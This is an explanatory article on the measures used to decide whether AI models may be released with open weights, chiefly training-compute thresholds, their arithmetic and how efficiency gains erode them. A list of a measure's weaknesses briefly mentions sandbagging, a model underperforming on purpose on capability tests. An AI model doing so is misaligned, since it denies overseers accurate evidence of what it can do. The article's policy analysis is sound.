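# Measures used to decide which AI models may be released with open weights

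## What a release threshold measures and what it has to do

An AI model such as a chatbot consists mostly of weights, also called parameters. These are numbers, often many billions of them, that are learned in training and determine how the model responds to any input. Some developers keep the weights private and offer a hosted model, which people use through a website or a programming interface. Others make an open-weight release, publishing the weights as files that anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all done this.

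A release threshold is a level, set in advance, of some measurable property of a model. When a model reaches that level, the developer must report the model, test it, or withhold its weights. Governments and companies have chosen quite different properties and consequences.

### What publication changes

After launching a hosted model, the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, filter requests and fix a fault for every user at once. It loses these controls if it publishes the weights, because users run the model on their own machines and can pass copies on. The US telecommunications agency NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party that could withdraw the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

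Users can also change the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training is stored in the weights, and a user with modest skill can often remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a small set of new data. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the altered model, so that others can use it without doing the fine-tuning themselves. They add, however, that the largest models need so much computing power to run and fine-tune that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

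A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back once they are public, so any evidence that should inform the decision must be available before release.

### Why rules use a stand-in for risk

A rule is meant to prevent future harm, which depends on people the developer has never met. Some industries nevertheless set limits directly on risk, meaning the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

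General-purpose AI models lack the long operating records and fairly narrow set of ways to fail that aircraft and reactors have. The danger a model poses depends on how many people want to misuse it, how capable they are, and how well their targets defend themselves, so the same model could be riskier in one year than in the next. Koessler and colleagues judge existing estimates of the risk too unreliable to settle decisions. Rules are therefore based on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the risk.

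Five proxies dominate the debate. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to train the model. Parameter count is the number of weights in the model. General benchmark scores show how well the model does on fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems. Dangerous-capability tests examine whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Comparison with available models shows how much ability a release would add to what people can already obtain, on the reasoning that a small addition brings little added risk.

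Some of these measures are more directly related to harm than others. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) links compute to risk through three correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is its error at predicting data; lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities; and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the imperfections compound. As an invented example, suppose each correlation were 0.8 and the deviations at each step were unrelated. Compute and risk would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and differences in compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. A dangerous-capability test avoids the first two steps by measuring capabilities directly, but it still doesn't account for the model's users or the defences against harm.

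### Reporting, reviewing, forbidding

A threshold can trigger a duty to report on a model or test it, a review of the model before a decision about release, or a ban on release. Discussions of "the threshold" often fail to distinguish these uses, even though a measure can be good enough for one and useless for another.

Most compute thresholds in law only trigger duties to report and test, and crossing one does not in itself stop anyone from publishing a model's weights. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, though it may argue that the model is harmless despite the compute. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026).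 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of those two states and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A 2023 US executive order also required reporting above 10^26 operations, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

Reviews are more common in companies' own policies. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, posted a policy on 3 December 2026 that bases the depth of review on how a model compares with others. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that a model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model in a risk area needs extra analysis and an internal committee's approval before its weights can be released. A model at the level of the best models of any kind cannot be published unless the analysis shows an adequate safety margin. The document was gone from DeepSeek's site by the next day, according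 to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), so its standing is unclear.

Outright bans based on compute appear mainly in proposals for international treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals. Four of them give figures, and the limits above which they would prohibit training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. One would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, the same figure at which the EU asks for a notification and some tests, so the figure alone is a poor guide to how strict a rule is.

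Koessler and colleagues think compute is too poor a proxy for risk to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, and that it should instead serve as a first filter. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that crude measures suit light, provisional requirements, while burdensome or final requirements need measures that follow risk more closely. The treaty drafters have some justification for using compute to ban training, since such a ban must apply before there is a model to test. That justification doesn't extend to a ban on publishing weights, because the developer can test the finished model before release.

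### Two ways to be wrong

Any threshold set on a proxy for danger will misclassify some models. It may wrongly clear a dangerous model or wrongly restrict a harmless one.

Withholding weights that should have been released does harm. Researchers can't inspect the model, hospitals and banks can't run it without sending their data elsewhere, and people who defend computer networks lose a tool. These losses are easy to undercount because nobody records the research that didn't happen. But the developer can reverse the mistake by publishing later, so the world mostly loses time. If a developer wrongly clears a hosted model, it can withdraw the model and limit the damage. It can't withdraw published weights, so anyone who keeps a copy can still use it to do harm.

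A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm if it is dangerous and goes out anyway, and B the benefit lost if it is harmless and stays in. Release is worthwhile on average only if p × H is smaller than (1 − p) × B, which is the same as

p < B / (B + H).

If H is 99 times B for published weights, release makes sense only if the chance of danger is below 1%. If a host who can shut the service down would cut the harm to nine times B, the limit for a hosted release rises to 10%. A model with a 5% chance of being dangerous should then be released as a hosted service but not as weights. These numbers are made up, but Tse and colleagues similarly argue that capability thresholds for open weights may need to be lower than those for hosted models.

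Much of the disagreement over open weights is about H and B. Someone who favours open release can accept the formula but dispute the values used for them. If an equally capable model is already free to download, H for the new one may be close to zero. If defenders make better use of open models than attackers do, B is larger than it looks.

The level of a threshold determines which kind of error is more common. Heim and Koessler observe that a compute threshold above today's most advanced models catches few models and may miss risky ones, while a threshold below them burdens many developers whose models turn out to be harmless. For a given measure, moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better measure, or a second one applied after the first.

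A second stage of testing can correct only one of the first filter's two kinds of error. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter flagged, with some extra paperwork. But they are never run on a dangerous model that the filter missed, which is a reason to set the first filter's threshold low.

### How to judge a measure

Heim and Koessler rate possible measures on a list of practical features. Those features can be put as six questions, adapted slightly here to the decision about publishing weights.

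- Does it follow risk? Specialised biological models, for example, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones, so a general compute limit can pass over them entirely.
- How early can anyone know it? A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. A capability test needs a model to test, and the number of users is uncertain until people have the model.
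- Can an outsider check it? A cloud company can count the computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design. Checking a capability score may mean running the tests again.
- How easily can a developer manipulate it? Companies can choose flattering tests, or let a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.
- How fast does it go out of date? A fixed number stays put while training methods improve.
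- What does it cost, in money and in expert time? Adding up operations is cheap. A serious estimate of risk takes specialists, and they still have to rely heavily on judgement.

No measure does well on all six. Heim and Koessler's own first-pass ranking, made in 2024, shows the pattern:

| Measure | Follows risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before release | Outsiders can verify |
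| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter count | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Yes | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |
| Observed harm | High | Low | Medium | No | Medium |

Some of compute's grades are generous. Outsiders could verify compute, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the three jurisdictions it examines all rely on figures that developers report themselves. The "high" for difficulty of circumvention is also disputable, because *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four known techniques for building a highly capable model while staying under a compute limit.

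The basic difficulty is that the first and second columns run in nearly opposite directions. Training compute is easy to count but only distantly related to harm, and harm itself is observed too late to inform the release decision. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes the same trade-off between compute and statistics on how people use a model after release, and finds researchers divided. Some support compute thresholds if regulators implement them well, some reject them as poor proxies, and others would use them only alongside measures closer to risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, though it gives pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong.

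By releasing a model in stages, developers can get a little of the evidence that usually arrives only after the weights are out. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through a programming interface, and released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. A hosted period can show how people try to misuse a model while the developer can still stop them. It gives weaker evidence of what they could do after retraining the weights, because the hosted version still has its safeguards on.

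## Training compute: how it is counted and how well it follows risk

Most laws that single out powerful AI models do so by training compute, partly because two facts about a model are enough to estimate it: the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in the training data, D. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model processes text. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the standard estimate is

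C = 6 × N × D.

The 6 is the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes two operations because it multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction, takes four because it consists of two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on each parameter, and the other finds how the error depends on each layer's inputs, which is needed to work out the changes to earlier layers.

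Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is nearly four times a 10^25 threshold and well under half of a 10^26 one.

Someone who can see the hardware but not the model can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, Llama's training would have taken roughly 200,000 chip-weeks. It would have taken more in practice because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

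Neither method is exact. The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, and any training after the main run. Heim and Koessler don't think this matters much, because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year. That is usually true, but the omissions could matter for one of the best open-weight models of 2026, whose training compute is almost exactly at a legal threshold.

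### Where the strongest open models fall

That model is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, so N in the formula is the number of parameters active for each token. The total still includes the compute used to train the other parameters, because it covers all tokens and different tokens train different parts of the model.

Two developers' technical reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) from Moonshot AI and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), give the figures needed for an estimate:

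| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Including attention or later training could easily put it over, so the estimate doesn't show whether the model crosses the threshold. Either way, DeepSeek used about a quarter of the compute Meta had used two years earlier and got a far more capable model. DeepSeek estimates that the model is three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

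Moonshot's next model, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), has 104 billion active parameters, so its training would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens. With as much data as Kimi K2, it would fall just below that level, and with as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would reach about twice that level. It would need some 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total, to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that California and New York use. Kimi K3 is probably below that threshold unless Moonshot used an extraordinary amount of compute for later training.

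Kimi K3 was nevertheless one of the strongest models in the world when it appeared in July 2026. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* cites Moonshot's results on dozens of benchmarks, where K3 beat every open competitor and most closed ones. On one test of AI agents doing office work, it came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). If the estimate of its training compute is right, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed the open model that most needed review.

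### Why regulators chose it anyway

Compute has one scientific advantage over the other easily obtained measures, which is that its effect on a model's loss, or prediction error, is predictable. When researchers train a series of models with increasing compute, the loss falls along a regular curve called a scaling law. Each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the error that further training could still remove. Developers use these curves to decide how large a model to train.

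Compute thresholds are also harder to evade than benchmark thresholds. With training methods held fixed, a developer who uses less compute gets a worse model, but a developer could lower a particular benchmark score without giving up much real ability. More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold spares most universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run, using optimistic 2024 prices and excluding staff and experiments.

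Heim and Koessler conclude from these features that compute should serve only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions, such as tight security around the weights, could apply as soon as the model exceeds the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if the tests find little danger. For an open-weight release, this would mean keeping the weights private until the tests are complete.

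Other fields also use an easily measured number to decide what needs closer study. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller assessment of ecological risk only if it does. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create for society.

The filter's threshold has to be low enough to select the right models, though. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier, the most advanced models of the day, between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. They described a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP as very cautious. All three DeepSeek and Kimi models in the table fall in that lower range.

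### From compute to capability

The best-known critique of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker then led the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turns much of the same argument into advice for policymakers, so the two papers are better treated as one critique than as independent confirmation. The Cohere paper separates the claim that more compute does not necessarily make a model more capable from the claim that a more capable model does not necessarily cause more harm.

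Hooker gives many examples of small models beating large ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than 5% of the parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years.

These examples are weaker than they look because they compare parameters, while the laws count compute. Falcon's developer trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Falcon took about five times as much compute, although it has 22 times as many parameters. Small models improved partly because developers trained them for longer, which a compute threshold does count. But Llama 3 8B still outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, mostly because of better data and methods.

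Hooker's objection about predicting capabilities is harder to answer. Scaling laws predict loss, but regulators care about what a model can do, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that broadly supports thresholds, gives the example of arithmetic in early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Performance stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then jumped.

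Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model must get five digits right to receive credit. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90%, and errors on different digits are independent, its score rises from about 3% to 59%. The underlying improvement is gradual, and scoring each digit separately would show it. This is only partly reassuring for a regulator, because harm, like a correct calculation, may depend on getting every step right. Predictability also varies by task. Hooker notes that code generation has scaled fairly regularly over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have scaled much more erratically.

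After the main training run, fine-tuning, access to tools and longer reasoning before an answer can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like an unenhanced one trained with 10^26. They argue that these techniques help large models at least as much as small ones, so they improve models across the board without changing their ranking much. They suggest that regulators could allow for future techniques by lowering the threshold by a factor of about ten.

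Training compute tracks ability best among models of the same period. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence from 2024, observes that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. But a fixed legal threshold also applies to models from different years, and compute is a poorer guide across years because, as methods improve, the same ability takes less of it. Llama 3.1 405B is over 10^25 FLOP, while the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be under it.

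### From capability to harm

Cohere compares judging an AI model's risk by its training compute to judging electricity's danger by its wattage, when the same current might run through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. A language model that searches a historical archive poses different risks from a similar one that summarises patients' notes in a hospital. Risk also depends on the training data and safety training. Hooker points out that two models trained with the same compute count as equally risky under this measure, even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

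This objection is partly weaker when deciding whether to publish weights. Users can often remove safety training, so leaving it out of a measure matters less than it would for a hosted model. Developers also have little control over where people use a model after release. A developer can't justify publication by citing the model's use in an archive if anyone can use the same weights in a hospital.

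The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the people who might misuse the model and the defences against them. A more capable model can help with more dangerous tasks, but it may also make fewer mistakes and be harder to manipulate. Heim and Koessler write that nobody can currently say which effect on risk is larger, because the data don't exist.

The link from capability to harm is weaker than the link from compute to capability. Researchers have measured how capability varies with compute on many models, and the dispute is about how widely the results scatter and how fast the relationship shifts. There are hardly any measurements for severe harm. Heim and Koessler likewise call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Hooker does cite evidence that larger models produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak private data they have memorised. But both patterns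 appear far below 10^25 FLOP, so they don't explain why a threshold should sit there. Hooker complains that no government has justified its chosen number, and defenders of the thresholds don't really supply a justification either.

Testing a model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities takes time and specialists, and without a filter such as a compute threshold, every startup would have to test every model this way. Transformer argues that this would entrench the largest companies. It also argues that compute thresholds exist to catch new and severe dangers at the frontier, so a government worried about chatbots' racial bias should use other rules.

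The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hooker would keep compute as one part of a broader risk index, and the defenders of compute thresholds would let test results decide what happens to a model. Even Hyperdimensional's sceptical essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts a threshold as a way to get a few large companies talking to the government, though not as a basis for rules that impose real costs.

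They differ over how much it matters when the filter misses a dangerous model. Transformer concedes that testing every model might catch some dangerous ones that a compute filter would miss, but argues that the gain is too small to justify the expense. That was a reasonable judgment in 2024, when the most capable models were also the ones trained with the most compute. It looks weaker for open weights in 2026, given the Kimi K3 estimate and because a developer can't recall a model after a mistake. Transformer suggests also covering models below the compute threshold if their capabilities match those of models above it. It admits that this is a fudge, and applying it would require at least some testing of models below the threshold.

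### One number for every kind of model

The 2023 US executive order set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and one a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", meaning the strings of letters that describe DNA or proteins. Such models can help design medicines, and perhaps also toxins or viruses, with far less compute than a general chatbot needs.

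ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, is an example of a model that the lower threshold could cover. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is about ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. A rule with a single threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have covered it.

EvolutionaryScale published the weights of only the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters. It offered the larger versions, up to 98 billion parameters, as hosted models. By the 6ND formula, the small version would have needed about 12 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP. The largest version was trained on fewer than 2 trillion, so the open model was almost certainly far below that threshold. The company had also filtered its training data, removing proteins from viruses and from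 a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. This filtering may have done as much for safety as the model's small size did, but it would barely change a compute count.

The 10^23 threshold for biological models is doubtful. Hooker reports that another protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold and that many more came within a factor of ten of it, with no clear sign that they were more dangerous than their predecessors. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. There is little research on scaling laws in the field, and data quality matters much more for specialised tools, such as those that predict a protein's structure, than for general models.

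The biological threshold can also miss relevant models because it applies only to those trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Suppose a general model is trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, 5% of it on biological sequences. That 5% is 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 45 times the biological threshold, but the threshold would not apply, and the model would still be below the general one. Hooker cites Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model of scientific text, as a real model that can work with biological sequences without having been trained mainly on them.

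Compute needs also differ among ordinary language models. A multilingual model requires more compute for each language it covers, while models that specialise in programming tend to require less. A single threshold can therefore burden a developer for serving more languages and exempt a smaller model that is better at writing code for cyberattacks. Separate thresholds for each field would help, but a regulator would have to define where each field ends and choose and defend a number for it.

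### How many models cross the line

A first filter saves work only if it selects a manageable number of models. In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how those numbers would grow:

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
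| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Their method starts with the total computing power available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one weighted three times as heavily. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest training run in a year uses between 5% and 50% of that year's training share.

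Kumar and Manning next divide the training share among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took roughly 90% of training compute, and each tenfold step down in size took about a tenth as much as the step above. They assume this pattern continues, fill each size class with randomly drawn models until its compute runs out, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

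The method's 90% intervals contained the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but those years were part of the 2017 to 2023 data used to fit it, which weakens the test. The intervals also don't account for a known gap in the underlying database. Epoch AI, the research group that keeps it, lists only notable models, such as widely cited or expensive ones, so the medians are probably too low. In the other direction, the list includes some models that any particular law would not cover, for example because their developers never offer them in the EU.

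The forecast counts hosted and open-weight models together, so it doesn't show how many release decisions a regulator would face. But if testing capacity doesn't keep up with the growing number of models, reviews will become slower or more superficial. Raising the threshold to shorten the queue would allow more strong open models to be released without review.

A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models from growing every year. Kumar and Manning find that a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. Hooker similarly proposes extra scrutiny for the top 5 to 10% of models on an index that includes more than compute, and compares this to the EU's poverty line, which moves with median income. However, a model could drop out of scope because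 a competitor had trained a larger one. That makes sense if society has adapted to models of that ability by then, but otherwise the model is as dangerous as before.

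## Why a fixed compute limit loses its meaning over time

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's advantage over Llama 3.1 405B, despite its smaller training run, is an example of rising algorithmic efficiency, meaning that models reach the same capability with fewer operations. Part of the gain comes from better architectures, or model designs. Transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots, make better use of large amounts of compute than the LSTM networks they replaced. Developers have also learned to filter training text and to match the amount of it better to the model's size. The best-known correction to that balance, Chinchilla scaling (2022), cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four in the largest models of the time.

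A threshold set at a fixed number of operations does not adjust for any of this, so the models just below it become more capable every year.

### A formula for the drift

Suppose the compute needed for some capability halves every T months. If it is C0 today, then t months from now it will be

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/T).

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every 8 months (T = 8). At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, takes 10^25 × 2^(−24/8), or 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, two years later. The requirement falls by a factor of ten after T × log2(10), or about 27 months. A developer could then match a model trained with exactly the threshold amount of compute while using a tenth as much.

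To get this estimate, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had scored on predicting text from Wikipedia and another standard collection. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of training data counts for a little more every year. The 95% interval for T is about 5 to 14 months, so the time to lose a factor of ten could be 17 to 47 months. The estimate covers only pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, and the data end before developers began training models to reason at length.

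### Faster and slower estimates

Newer estimates mostly show that a fixed limit loses its meaning faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, it uses three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta applied the same recipe at several sizes within each generation, which shows how much capability extra compute adds. The paper attributes the rest of the improvement among leading models to better methods, which it estimates at a sixfold gain a year. The estimate depends heavily on which generation is used, and is fourfold with Llama 2 but twentyfold with Llama 3.1.

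Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, took several levels on an index of ten benchmarks and measured how fast the least compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a 16-fold fall a year, while an average weighted by Scher's own judgement was about 60-fold. Results for single levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, which is hard to take at face value. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

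The low-end estimate comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which used records from a public contest where entrants tried to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. With data and model size held constant, efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year. Adding a rough allowance for better data raised this to 2.2-fold.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from February 2026, reviews most of this work and settles on a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Putting each rate into the formula gives very different lifetimes for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP:

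| Estimate | Gain per year | Halving time | What took 10^25 FLOP takes, two years later | Time to lose a factor of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach, fixed data and small models | 1.6× | 18 months | 3.9 × 10^24 | 59 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 8 months | 1.25 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 months |
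| Scher, median | 16× | 3 months | 3.9 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach excludes most of the ways models improve, while Scher includes almost all of them, even distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger one's outputs. The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves distilled models out. Benchmark-based rates are probably also somewhat inflated, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and recent models get part of their score by reasoning for longer, which uses compute that nobody counts as training.

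For open-weight release, the relevant rate is how quickly other developers can match a known capability by any means. That favours the broader estimates, which give faster rates, even though they rest on less data. One commenter called Scher's method unreliable but still expected the compute needed for one capability level to fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

The agreement among the slower estimates is also weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put the halving time between 6 and 8 months. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive. Another, *The Price of Progress* (2025), based its figure of about threefold a year on the falling price of running open models rather than on the compute needed to train them.

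A simpler check supports the view that training efficiency improves at least a few-fold a year. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this comparison that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year. "Several-fold a year" therefore seems a safe estimate, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure. If a compute threshold isn't revised, then within one to two years a model trained at that threshold can probably match one that would have needed ten times the compute when the threshold was set.

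### Gains that grow with scale

The formula also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. Efficiency is estimated to have improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but the paper's experiments on small models, together with other published results, account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

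Much of the rest seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with compute. In their experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. They estimate that the switch to transformers and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. This estimate relies on a large extrapolation, from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to 10^23 FLOP.

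A single halving time may not fit every threshold. A limit of 10^23 FLOP for biological models and one of 10^26 for general models could become outdated at different rates. The decline in the compute needed for a given capability could also be much less regular than the formula implies. A threshold might stay useful for some years until one discovery cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten. Better data would presumably produce a steadier decline, and Epoch AI thinks data explain a large share of recent progress.

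### More developers below, stronger models above

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lets more developers afford a given capability. The performance effect gives each developer a better model for the same money.

If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the compute needed halves every 8 months, a developer with 10^26 FLOP can build the model now, one with 10^25 FLOP can build it in 27 months, and one with 10^24 FLOP can build it in 53 months. By then, the first developer can use 10^26 FLOP to build a model that would have needed 10^28 FLOP at the start, so its lead is just as large. In practice, the leaders' compute budgets also grow, which widens their lead.

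Cheaper hardware adds to the access effect without changing the number of operations a given capability requires. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. Combined with an eight-month halving time for the required operations, this halves the cost of a given capability every six months.

The two effects call for opposite changes to a threshold. A regulator worried about a particular ability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, has to lower the threshold as models need less compute to gain that ability. A regulator who wants to examine the most advanced models, whatever they can do, has to raise it. Otherwise more and more ordinary models will cross it, as Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 FLOP shows.

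The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models'. Heim and Koessler take this to mean a group of models that changes over time, so the compute threshold should rise with the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, which is about preventing the training of catastrophically dangerous models, concludes that a threshold must come down once developers can train such models below it. These positions don't really conflict, because the thresholds serve different purposes. A rule for releasing weights is closer to Barnett's, since the people who download a model can misuse it whether or not it is still among the best.

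### Computing after pretraining

A model's training compute would become a poorer guide to its abilities even if pretraining stopped improving. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the behaviour behind successful attempts more likely. This has produced models that reason at length before they answer. On science and mathematics benchmarks, the first reasoning models did about as well as earlier models with ten times the training compute, according to an estimate that Epoch AI cites. The EU's threshold covers the "cumulative" compute used for training, so it can include reinforcement learning, but the operations this adds to the count are too few to reflect the gain in ability.

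Reasoning uses inference compute, the computing a model does when it runs. A model can use more of it by working through a problem in more steps, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises by roughly the same amount each time inference compute is multiplied by the same factor.

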